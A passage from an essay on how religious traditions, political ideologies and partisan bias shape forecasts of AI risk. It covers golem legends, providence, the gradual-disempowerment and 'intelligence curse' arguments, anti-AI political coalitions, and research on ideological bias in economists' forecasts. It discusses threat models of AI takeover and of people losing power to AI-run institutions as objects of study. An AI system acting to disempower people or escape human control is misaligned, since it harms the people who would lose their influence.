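The golem of Jewish tradition is a much older artificial man. In the Talmud, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and returns him to dust. Zeira's test was a little like Turing's in that it relied on conversation, and a modern chatbot would have passed it. Around 1700, Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi considered whether a golem could count toward the ten men that Jewish law requires for public prayer. He decided it could not, partly because Zeira had destroyed one without committing murder.

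Later stories credit Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague with making a golem that protected the city's Jews. In some versions it runs wild, and in one it keeps carrying water until the house floods because nobody has told it to stop. Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, used the golem in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) to warn about machines that do exactly what we ask instead of what we want. The flood story shows that people could believe an artificial being had no soul and still imagine losing control of it, though a legend isn't evidence about software.

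Muslim theologians debated whether created things have any power of their own. In the eleventh century, al-Ghazali argued that when fire touches cotton, God, not the fire, burns the cotton. His Ash'ari school taught that God creates human acts too, and that people "acquire" them and so are responsible for them. The rival Mu'tazili school held that people must produce their own acts, or God could not justly punish them.

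In the Ash'ari view, God causes every event directly, so AI causes nothing, and neither does fire. Ash'aris still expect fire to burn houses because God normally acts in regular patterns, and they can forecast AI from evidence like anyone else. The Quran also tells how Jesus shaped a bird from clay and breathed into it, and it came alive with God's permission. A Muslim could therefore accept something like Turing's argument that God could give a soul to a machine, just as he could to an elephant. These are inferences from old doctrines, and Muslim scholars writing about AI today may draw others.

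### Where persons and things are closer

Buddhists generally deny that anyone has a permanent soul. They see a person as a changing stream of physical and mental processes, so lacking a soul can't distinguish machines from people. They ask instead whether something is sentient. In conversations with scientists published in 1992, the Dalai Lama would not rule out a stream of consciousness entering a computer under the right conditions. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori had gone further in *The Buddha in the Robot* (1974), writing that robots have buddha-nature, the potential for awakening.

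In Shinto, Japan's indigenous tradition, spirits called kami can dwell in mountains, trees and sometimes objects people have made. The distinction between a tool and a person is less obvious in a culture shaped by both Shinto and Buddhism. Since 2015, for example, a Buddhist temple near Tokyo has held memorial services for broken Aibo robot dogs.

Seeing a spirit in a machine makes the agent view easier to accept, but it doesn't settle whether the machine will be friendly. In Japanese folklore, old tools can come alive and take revenge on the owners who threw them out, which counts against the conclusion people sometimes draw that the Japanese have less reason to fear AI. Neither seeing a spirit in a machine nor denying it a soul settles what the machine will be able to do.

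### Providence and the end of the world

Believers' forecasts of catastrophe may depend less on their views about souls than on what they think God will allow. In 2019, a group of evangelical leaders wrote that they did not fear the future, because nothing people create can thwart God's plan of redemption. This is a belief in providence, the idea that God cares for the world and directs its history. Some believers take it as a promise that humanity will survive until God brings history to an end.

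Suppose two forecasters agree that AI would have a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity if God did nothing. One is 90 percent sure that God would prevent it, so her estimate is 1 percent, while the other's stays at 10 percent. Their estimates differ by a factor of ten even if they agree about every technical question. To bring her estimate in line with the other, a critic would have to argue about theology, because new evidence about AI would move both estimates together.

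Belief in providence justifies a lower forecast only for outcomes God has promised to prevent. The Bible describes people living through a flood, slavery and exile, so providence gives little reason to expect fewer job losses or less brutal dictatorships. The Vatican doesn't rule out even larger catastrophes. It describes technological progress as part of God's plan but quotes Pope Francis's warning that people are free to choose "mutual destruction". If God leaves that choice to people, a Catholic forecaster has to estimate what they will choose.

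End-times belief can instead raise estimates of AI autonomy. Many American evangelicals are premillennialists, who expect the world to get worse until Christ returns and reigns for a thousand years. The Book of Revelation describes an image that speaks and has people killed for refusing to worship it, and a mark without which no one can buy or sell. Someone who expects these events soon can easily see AI in them. The Vatican also cites the verse about the speaking image, but it does so to warn against worshipping AI and doesn't try to date the end.

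Premillennialists may expect more catastrophe but still doubt that machines will wipe out humanity, because they believe Christ would return first. Postmillennialists expect a long period of improvement before he returns, which makes it easier for them to see AI as part of that improvement. Both groups draw on the Book of Revelation. Earlier readers identified its mark of the beast with barcodes and credit cards, which is a good reason to distrust attempts to match prophecy to new technology, though not a reason to think AI is safe. Surveys would be needed to show how many believers reason in any of these ways.

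### Geraci's secular apocalypse

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci argued that popular books by secular forecasters such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil tell the same kind of story as ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, the present world is divided between good and bad forces, people feel trapped in it, and a perfect world, where the saved will have better bodies, is about to replace it. The ancient writers expected God to bring about this change, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil rely on evolution and accelerating technology, and expect people to escape death by moving their minds into machines. Geraci also thought such promises helped win prestige and funding for research.

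A forecast can resemble a religious story and still be right. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities, and the survivors found a peaceful world state. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and conceived of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. Wells was broadly right about the bombs, but no peaceful world state followed. The apocalyptic plot could not have told a reader in 1914 which prediction to believe.

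If stories of doom and salvation spread easily whether or not they are true, the popularity of an AI forecast that resembles them is weak evidence for it. Its supporters still need to defend each step of the argument, and critics need to say which step fails.

The pattern also fits optimistic forecasts better than the bleakest warnings about AI takeover. In ancient apocalypses the faithful are saved, whereas in these warnings AI kills everyone, including the people who predicted it.

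## Why do opposed traditions share a fear of disempowerment?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how disempowerment might come about through ordinary decisions by firms, governments and consumers, even if no AI wanted power and every system did what its owner asked.

"Gradual Disempowerment" begins with the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees it. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the systems need human labor and thought. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to labor for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy.

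AI could weaken people's influence both as workers and as consumers. A strike achieves little if software can do the strikers' work, and people without wages have little to spend. Where a system already rewards harm, AI could pursue the reward more effectively. Social media companies profit from keeping people scrolling, for example, and AI could test far more ways to do that.

States and cultures could also come to depend less on people. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Harmful ideas have needed living people to spread them, so a movement that destroyed its followers tended to die out. If AI firms paid the taxes, AI ran the security forces and AI spread the ideas, these limits on governments and harmful ideas would weaken.

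People might try to use one system to correct another, such as by passing a law to protect jobs, but a company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against that law. If all three systems drift away from serving people, people may become unable to command resources or influence events. Kulveit and colleagues think people could stay comfortable as this happens, or could become unable to afford food and energy.

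The argument depends on the claim that powerful people look after those they need. The sociologist Charles Tilly gave this some historical support by arguing that rulers became more responsive because they needed taxes and soldiers. But slaveholders needed the people they enslaved and used violence to make them work, so being needed helps people only if they can refuse. Many countries support citizens who are too disabled to work, so need is only one of several causes of decent treatment. The forecast therefore depends on how well the other causes could protect people who are no longer needed.

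### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) looks for evidence in rentier states, countries that depend on revenue from oil or minerals. Many of them have poor, badly governed populations despite their wealth. Drago and Laine think that governments and companies that depend on AI profits would have similarly little reason to invest in people.

Suppose a government spends $1,000 on training a worker who then pays $1,500 more in tax over her life, so the government gains $500. If AI does her job instead, she pays no extra tax and the government loses the whole $1,000. It may still train her because voters demand it or because it is right, but it no longer has a financial reason to do so.

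Oil money has had different results in different countries. Drago and Laine cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources. In Oman, the number of children who died young fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell from 263 to 109. The political scientists who made the comparison think autocrats share more wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine argue that AI surveillance and cheap drones could remove that threat.

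Norway is the most hopeful case. Its oil fund holds over $300,000 per citizen, and it remains one of the world's strongest democracies. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that an established democracy could survive a large income from AI. But Norway still relies on human workers, officials and soldiers, so it shows only that a democracy can survive needing less tax from its citizens.

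AI also differs from oil in that competition among many companies selling similar AI could push down its price and leave less profit for anyone to capture. Workers would still lose their bargaining power, since cheaper AI would make them easier to replace.

Drago and Laine make a forecast that people can check. They expect to see the curse taking hold when other countries depend on AI companies for revenue about as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil. Oil supplies about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

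### What each tradition thinks people would lose

Each tradition fears losing something that its view of people makes especially important. The table gives typical answers, though members of every tradition disagree.

| Tradition | What people lose | Who ends up with power |
|---|---|---|
| Marxist | Bargaining power, because they can no longer stop production | The owners of the machines, or capital itself if competition dictates what owners do |
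| Liberal | The ability to consent to government and to check those who govern | A state or company that nobody can restrain, or AI systems that officials obey without understanding |
| Conservative | Independence and the means to support a family | A technology elite or, for some populists, the machines |
| Catholic | The dignity of developing oneself and serving others through work | Developers and owners whom nobody holds to account |

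Workers could lose bargaining power well before AI does most jobs. Automation can add to Marx's reserve army of the unemployed, and it can also divide the people who still have jobs, as Balcazar argues in *AI taking your job isn't the only problem, it's dividing workers too*. An assembler on a production line in the United States earns about 70 percent of what a machine specialist earns. The specialist benefits from automation and loses more by striking, so she has less reason to join the assembler on strike. Paolo Natali argues in The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* that AI eliminates jobs before the people in them come to see themselves as a class. He wants displaced workers to own part of the machines that replaced them.

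Liberals worry more about what happens to elections. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which politicians leave so much lawmaking to AI that voters are choosing between people who decide very little. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very harmful outcome. He thinks AI could also create abundance and unprecedented freedom.

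Because the traditions disagree about what people would lose, they would accept different remedies. A monthly payment from the government might satisfy a liberal who could still vote that government out. A conservative might see the payment as a new form of dependence, and a Catholic would object that it replaces a worker's income but not her work. Some Marxists would want the public to own the AI, which would give much power to a state that many liberals and conservatives want to restrain.

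### Could votes, property and taxes protect people?

Retired people already have political power without working, and politicians hesitate to cut their pensions. But retirees live among workers, who defend pensions partly because they expect to draw one. Elections also depend on people to carry out the result. Today, officials and soldiers can refuse to help a president who ignores an election, but if AI did their jobs, only whoever controlled the AI could refuse.

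People who own shares in AI companies could grow rich without working, though this would be little help to people who own nothing. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that shareholders' wealth would preserve their influence. They cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of English landowners, who were in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs during it. Many of those families stayed wealthy for generations, so the example is better evidence that shareholders could lose influence than that they could lose their comfort.

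Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the owners of AI and sharing the money would solve the economic problem by making people more dependent on the state. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes suffers if they stop working or paying, but once they rely on its payments, it can threaten to withhold the money. A dividend protected by a constitution would be harder to cut, but courts would still have to enforce that protection.

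Democracy spread while machines took over much of farming and manufacturing, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people were still necessary, and that industrial states needed educated workers and large armies. This history seems to be the best source of reassurance, but if they are right about why rulers shared power, it supports their mechanism and is little evidence about an economy that doesn't need people.

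Competition could also weaken each of these protections, for example if a country that taxes AI heavily falls behind its rivals. Competition doesn't always have this effect, since rich countries banned child labor and built welfare states while competing with each other. But those policies also gave employers healthier and better-educated workers, a benefit that would matter much less to them if AI did the work.

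In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios show societies sliding toward catastrophe without resisting. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues leave out feedback that could slow the decline, such as protest, and include only feedback that speeds it. This is a little unfair, because they discuss protest and regulation and explain why both might fail. But he is right that people react to what they expect, and he thinks fear of advanced AI could transform politics before the technology arrives.

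### The coalitions so far

Some of that reaction has begun. When Congress considered a provision to block state AI laws in 2025, its opponents included Senator Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives and Steve Bannon, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The preamble lists "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" among its concerns. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reported the launch on October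 22.

Other signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti and the evangelical leader Walter Kim. Hardin (2026) quotes some signatories' reasons in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell cited the risk of extinction, Kim wanted clear moral limits, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about advertising and harm to children.

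The institute then brought about 90 people to a private meeting in New Orleans in January 2026, which led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration combines the traditions' concerns. It opposes AI monopolies, defends families and faith communities, and says that changes to work need democratic support. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and David Autor. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that at least 94 percent of attendees approved each principle.

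Working together has been harder than agreeing on principles. Humans First held a cross-party meeting in a New York church hall in March 2026, but relaunched a month later as a conservative organization. Its new leader, the Tea Party veteran Amy Kremer, told the Washington Examiner that left and right operate too differently to work together (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). Some Trump allies suspect the group of being a front for AI safety donors, which Kremer denies. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that conservative outlets have disavowed the group.

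The institute also organized the Pro-Human Assembly in September. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders and Bannon both attacked the industry's power there, but that Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American technology. According to *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026), Sanders wanted Congress to act, while Bannon favored an order from President Trump.

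Eight days later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill's definition of superintelligence covers systems able to plan and carry out humanity's "destruction or disempowerment". The bill has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

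### Is their agreement evidence?

Agreement between people with opposed beliefs is stronger evidence of a real danger if they reached their conclusions independently. Suppose a forecaster gives disempowerment a 20 percent chance, and each of four groups is twice as likely to warn of it if the danger is real as if it isn't. Four independent warnings multiply the odds by 16 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1, which raises the estimate to 80 percent. If three of the groups merely repeat the first, the odds only double, and the estimate rises to 33 percent.

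The coalitions are closer to the second case. One institute organized the statement, the declaration and the assembly. Nguyen reports that the institute deliberately kept the AI industry out of the New Orleans meeting, so the 94 percent shows agreement among invited guests. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said her union and the institute had been on "parallel tracks" without knowing it. But she was comparing the institute's views with her union's guidelines for AI in schools, so her remark is weak support for a forecast about human power.

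Opposition to technology companies could also explain much of the agreement, since people can oppose a company's power without expecting its products to end human control. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) found that critics had different reasons but all worried that the companies cared more about profit than about ordinary people. In AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap*, Bannon says that the technology "broligarchs" unite the populist left and right.

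This explanation doesn't fit everyone. Cappelletti reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders bill, although they could lose their jobs as a result. Some company leaders also want more oversight, though regulation could help them by burdening smaller rivals. The employees know the technology better than most politicians, but the ones Cappelletti quotes warned of catastrophe, not a gradual loss of influence. People can also support a ban even if they think the danger is unlikely, provided the harm would be great enough.

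The traditions are more independent than the coalitions. Marxists, liberals, conservatives and Catholics worried about people losing power long before the institute existed, and they drew on different experiences of factories, monarchs, revolutions and poverty. Their shared worry somewhat supports the claim that people who lose economic leverage often lose political power too. It can't show that AI will take away that leverage, because none of these traditions formed its view by studying AI.

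Researchers could separate the forecast of disempowerment from hostility to the companies by asking coalition members what they would expect if a democratic government owned the most capable AI. People who mainly fear the companies should be much less worried. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that the danger would remain, because that government would still need its citizens less.

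## When is a prior a bias, and has ideology biased experts before?

Someone who has long believed that owners use machines to weaken workers will read a report of AI layoffs differently from someone who has long believed that markets find new work for people. Both may be reasoning well. Under Bayes' rule, which determines how far new evidence should move a prior, two careful people can still disagree after reading the same report.

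### How far evidence should move a forecast

In its simplest form, the rule is a weighted average:

forecast = w × evidence + (1 − w) × prior

w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

Variance measures spread, so prior variance is large when forecasters are unsure of their starting view, and noise variance is large when the evidence is unreliable. The weight on the evidence, w, is therefore close to 1 for an unsure forecaster with good evidence and close to 0 for a confident forecaster with poor evidence. The rule is exact for quantities with bell-shaped uncertainty. It is only approximate for probabilities, but close enough to show how disagreement persists.

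Suppose two equally confident forecasters start with 10 and 60 percent chances that AI will eliminate most office jobs by some date. Then a study estimates the chance at 40 percent. If the study's noise variance equals their prior variance, the weight on the study, w, is 1/2, so they move to 25 and 50 percent, and the gap shrinks from 50 points to 25. If the noise variance is four times their prior variance, w is only 1/5, so they move to 16 and 56 percent and are still 40 points apart.

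Weak evidence therefore leaves more room for ideology, even if nobody makes a mistake. But 16 independent studies as noisy as the second one would narrow the gap to 10 points. If all 16 share a flaw, though, such as sampling the same unrepresentative group of firms, they may narrow it little more than one study would.

People can also misapply the rule. Suppose the study is the more reliable one, but the second forecaster is overconfident and uses a prior variance that is a quarter of what her knowledge justifies. She will give the study a weight of 1/5 and revise her forecast to 56 percent instead of 50. To an observer, she will look just like someone who sensibly discounted a poor study.

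### How a lean compounds along a chain

Disagreements compound when a forecast requires several steps to happen in turn, as many forecasts of AI takeover do. If one forecaster gives each of six steps a probability of 80 percent and another gives each 50 percent, their overall estimates are 26 percent and 1.6 percent. If they disagreed this way about only one step and both gave the others 80 percent, their estimates would be 26 and 16 percent. Most of the larger gap therefore comes from differing in the same direction at every step, which a broad theory of agency could easily cause.

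A slight lean at every link can cut the final estimate by more than half. If each of the six links gets 70 percent instead of 80, the chain gives 12 percent instead of 26. A lean that small is hard to notice at any one link, because it could take a hundred or more resolved forecasts to show reliably that the events someone calls 80 percent likely happen only 70 percent of the time.

The choice of steps can also bias an estimate. A skeptic who divides a story into 12 steps will get a much lower probability than one who divides the same story into six, unless the first skeptic assigns each step a higher probability to compensate. Someone who considers only one route to a takeover will also leave out the probability of the others.

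### A test for bias

To find out whether ideology biases forecasts, researchers can compare forecasts with what happened and see whether ideology predicts the errors. The usual tool is a regression, a method for estimating how one quantity changes with another:

forecast − outcome = a + b × ideology + chance

If ideology is coded as 0 for one camp and 1 for the other, a is the first camp's average error and b is the difference between the two camps' average errors. If b is further from zero than chance would easily explain, ideology predicts error.

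But b alone doesn't show which camp is biased. Suppose one camp predicts average economic growth of 2 percent a year and the other predicts 3 percent for the same years. If growth averages 2 percent, the second camp was too optimistic. If it averages 3 percent, the first was too pessimistic, and if it averages 2.5 percent, both were off by half a percentage point. In all three cases b is one percentage point, because it is the gap between the two forecasts. To find out which camp was wrong, researchers need each camp's average error (a for the first and a + b for the second), which they can't calculate without outcomes.

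Tests for bias also need many separate outcomes. If a thousand forecasters all miss the same recession, their forecasts have still been tested against only one event. An AI takeover would happen at most once, and probably nobody would score the forecasts afterward. The best evidence on whether ideology biases experts therefore comes from subjects with long records, mainly economics and politics.

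### Economists and the president's party

The Wall Street Journal regularly asks professional economists to forecast the American economy and, unusually, publishes their names. In *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025) used those names to find out the forecasters' politics. They searched political donations, voter registrations and work for partisan groups, and identified the affiliation of 122 of more than 300 economists (Lakdawala, 2025, in The Conversation). The study covers 1986 to 2023 (Wake Forest University, *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?*).

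When a Republican was president, Republican economists forecast growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic economists did. That is 10 to 15 percent of average growth. Under Democratic presidents, the two groups made nearly identical forecasts. An earlier version of the study under the same title, by Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023), covers 55 Democrats and 56 Republicans and gives their average forecasts of growth two quarters ahead:

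| | Democratic economists | Republican economists |
|---|---|---|
| Under Democratic presidents | 2.60% | 2.64% |
| Under Republican presidents | 2.68% | 3.11% |

The Republicans' growth forecasts rose when their party held the White House, while the Democrats' hardly changed. This doesn't necessarily mean the Republicans were the biased ones. If Republican presidents really did bring faster growth, the Democrats were wrong to leave their forecasts where they were.

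The researchers therefore compared the forecasts with the growth figures, and found that Republican economists were less accurate than Democratic economists under Republican presidents. In the 2023 version, the average Republican forecast missed by 3.16 points in those years and the average Democratic forecast by 2.96. Under Democratic presidents, the average Republican forecast missed by 1.39 points and the average Democratic forecast by 1.33.

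This result is less secure than the gap itself, which remains when the researchers allow for recessions or leave out any one president. When Kay and colleagues simply compared individual economists' errors, the Republicans' extra inaccuracy under Republican presidents was well within what chance could produce. It became statistically significant, meaning that chance would rarely produce so large a difference, once they allowed for each economist's usual accuracy and for how hard each month was to forecast. These errors also show only how far off a forecast was, not whether it was too high or too low. All four American recessions in the period began under Republican presidents, so anyone who was optimistic in those years was likely to look inaccurate. The record covers too few presidents to rule out that some of the Republicans' errors were bad luck.

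The two groups did not differ in their forecasts of inflation, unemployment or interest rates. Kay and colleagues explain this with a version of the updating rule. Growth is harder to forecast, so economists give more weight to their priors, which differ by party. The surge in inflation after the pandemic is a small check on this explanation. Inflation had been close to 2 percent for most of the period, but when it became hard to predict under President Biden, Republican economists forecast higher inflation than Democrats did. This is one episode, and in the 2023 version Kay and colleagues mention another possible reason for the contrast: forecasters may think politics affects growth more than it affects the other figures.

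The priors seem to be about taxes. Using Google search data, the researchers found that Republican economists became more optimistic when tax cuts were in the news. They conclude that these economists sincerely expect more growth from tax cuts than Democrats do, and aren't just cheering for their side. If so, Republicans might also have been gloomier when President Clinton raised taxes in 1993. The averages show no such gloom under Democratic presidents as a group, but there could have been some in particular years.

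A forecaster with strong views might also publish a number she doesn't believe. *Biased Forecasts and Voting* examines whether professional forecasters did this before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. In its model, a forecaster who prefers one result has to choose between misleading voters and keeping a reputation for honesty. A regression of forecast errors on ideology would capture both this kind of dishonesty and sincere mistakes, without separating them.

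Households show a similar contrast between what they know well and what they don't. *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (2026) uses surveys spanning 12 presidential elections since 1980 and finds that Americans' expectations for the national economy reverse sharply when the White House changes party, but their expectations for their own finances and jobs do not. The updating rule predicts this, since people have better evidence about their own paychecks. But these swings in expectations barely change spending, so some people may be expressing party loyalty more than a forecast they would act on.

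Lakdawala argues that averaging many experts' forecasts cancels out their individual biases only if those biases point in opposite directions and are about equally strong. If half the economists are 0.4 points too optimistic and the rest are accurate, the average is 0.2 points too high, however many economists take part. Likewise, if most of the AI experts in a survey share one view of what machines can become, averaging their forecasts would not remove any bias that view introduces.

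### Does ideology shape the evidence too?

So far both forecasters have read the evidence in the same way. Suppose instead that each reads the study pointing to 40 percent as ten points closer to their own view, so one takes it to mean 30 percent and the other 50. If they weight prior and evidence equally, they end up at 20 and 55 percent, 35 points apart instead of 25. If they keep reading every study this way, no amount of evidence will bring them closer than 20 points.

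The researchers who produce the evidence might lean in the same way. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams received the same data and the same question, whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. Before they began, the researchers said whether they wanted immigration laws tougher or more relaxed. The teams then estimated 1,253 statistical models, with results from strongly negative to strongly positive. After adjusting for the teams' disciplines, experience and size, Borjas and Breznau found that pro-immigration teams reported more positive effects than anti-immigration teams. The difference was as large as the gap between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the estimates.

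Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced these numbers but found that they depend on a coding error that effectively left out 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. After correcting it, they no longer found a statistically significant effect of ideology. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that they see no reason to change their conclusions.

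The dispute is about how to sort teams by discipline. Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that the adjustment compares teams with others in the same category. Each of the four teams was alone in its category, so it dropped out of the estimate. Someone could defend those categories, but the result should not depend on them. Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 models and could not distinguish the effect of ideology from zero in 81 of them. Borjas and Breznau had earlier run 883 models and found an effect in 88 percent of them, although they used a looser standard of significance than usual.

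In a preprint of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) add that their critics have rechecked more than ten studies and never found one that held up. That may be a reason to read the critics carefully, but it doesn't settle what to do with the four teams.

This experiment is weak evidence either way on whether ideology biases research. Only nine of the 71 teams were anti-immigration, too few to reveal a moderate effect. Even if the original result were correct, it would show only that the two sides' estimates differed, not which side was wrong, because nobody knows the true effect of immigration on support for social programs. Borjas and Breznau did find that other researchers, who judged the methods without seeing the results, rated the moderate teams' methods highest, but concede that an unconventional method might come closer to the truth.

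Experiments can hold the evidence fixed and change only how welcome it is. In a classic study that Borjas and Breznau describe, each psychologist reviewed one of two manuscripts about student activists that were identical except for the conclusion. Left-leaning reviewers rated the manuscript higher when it concluded that the activists had greater well-being. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, showed 2,425 economists in 19 countries statements by well-known economists and randomly changed or removed the names attached to them. Participants agreed less with the same statement when it was attributed to a less mainstream economist or to no one. Javdani and Chang take this as evidence of both ideological and authority bias.

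Such experiments face an objection that *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* calls the "Bayesian counterexplanation", which is that a double standard for evidence can come from a prior. If a thermometer reads 40°C on a snowy day, we sensibly suspect the thermometer. Similarly, someone with good reasons to believe a claim may reasonably suspect a study that contradicts it, and an economist may reasonably give more credit to a name she trusts. The double standard becomes a bias if the prior was badly founded or the person gives it too much weight, and we again need outcomes to find out whether either is true.

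Experts' politics can also show in their work without making it wrong. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) predicted economists' political behavior fairly accurately from phrases in their academic papers. But a left-leaning economist may simply write more about unions and a right-leaning one more about regulation, and both may get their facts right.

### Tetlock's scorecard

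In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began a much broader test of expert forecasts, which he published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists to predict elections, wars, inflation and other events, then compared their predictions with what happened. The writer Dan Gardner and Tetlock recount in Cato Unbound (2011) that about 280 experts made some 28,000 predictions. On average, the experts did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule of predicting more of the same.

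Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, explains that the baseline for guessing was a 33 percent chance for each of three possible outcomes. The experts barely beat this baseline, although they did better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Knowing more about a subject raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90 percent sure of something, it happened only about 70 percent of the time.

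*Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, the summary of a talk by Tetlock (2007), reports that conservative experts were no more or less accurate than liberal ones, and optimists no more or less accurate than pessimists. In the book's opening chapter, which Barnes & Noble excerpts, Tetlock writes that "what experts think matters far less than how they think".

Tetlock divided forecasters into hedgehogs and foxes, terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply a single theory to many subjects and explain their forecasts with great confidence. Foxes combine ideas from different traditions and change their minds more readily. The foxes were more accurate, and the hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts, although they occasionally predicted a surprising event, such as the civil war in Yugoslavia. There were hedgehogs of every persuasion, including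 socialists, libertarians, and environmentalists who expected an apocalypse.

In terms of the updating rule, hedgehogs act as if their prior variance were too small. In his review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes a related mistake. A careful forecaster considers how likely an event would be if her view were right and if it were wrong. Suppose an economist's theory implies a 90 percent chance that AI will raise unemployment, but she thinks the theory is only 70 percent likely to be right. If the chance would be 30 percent were the theory wrong, her forecast should be 72 percent (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30). Tetlock's experts almost always gave the equivalent of the 90 percent, as if their theory could not be wrong.

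This suggests that a Marxist, a libertarian or a Thomist could forecast AI well by treating their tradition as one source of ideas among several. But Tetlock's finding about politics doesn't rule out that ideology causes bias, because groups with opposite biases can be equally accurate. If liberals overestimate a left-wing government's chances of success by ten points and conservatives underestimate them by ten, a comparison of accuracy might show no difference between the groups, while the regression of errors on ideology would show a 20-point gap.

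Tetlock's memories of the 1980s fit this pattern. He recalls that liberals were sure President Reagan was dangerous and conservatives were sure the Soviet Union was permanent, so neither side expected what happened after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power.

From 2011, an American intelligence research agency ran larger forecasting tournaments, in which Tetlock's team found that it could identify and train unusually good forecasters. The most accurate, who were generalists, became known as superforecasters, and researchers have since asked them about AI. Their tournament record is a good reason to listen to them, but it comes mostly from questions that resolved within a year or so. Gardner and Tetlock compare political forecasting to weather forecasting, which is reliable for a few days and then rapidly gets worse. Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to questions about the end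 of the century.

Scoring also requires forecasts that people can't reinterpret later. After an event happened, many of Tetlock's experts remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. Others defended failed forecasts by saying that they had almost been right, or would be proved right in time. Anyone who predicts an event without a date can use the second defense. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil predict full automation this way, so if machines haven't taken every job by 2060, they can still say it is on the way.

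## Do politics and religion predict what people expect of AI?

Ideology can bias forecasts of AI only if it is connected with what people expect. Researchers can use surveys to look for that connection before the outcomes are known, but few surveys include questions about views of human agency. Most measure party, left-right ideology or religion instead, and they cover people's worries about AI more often than how likely people think an outcome is.

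### Complementers and Substituters

In a November 2023 survey, Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez, together with Bart Bonikowski and Peter Loewen, asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whether AI would complement workers' skills or replace them, and how it would affect wages, hiring and prices. Their paper, "Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI", appeared in Public Opinion Quarterly.

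They sorted people with latent class analysis, a method for finding hidden groups behind patterns of answers. Researchers choose how many groups to look for, and a computer estimates each group's size and how likely its members are to give each answer. It can then calculate how likely each person is to belong to each group.

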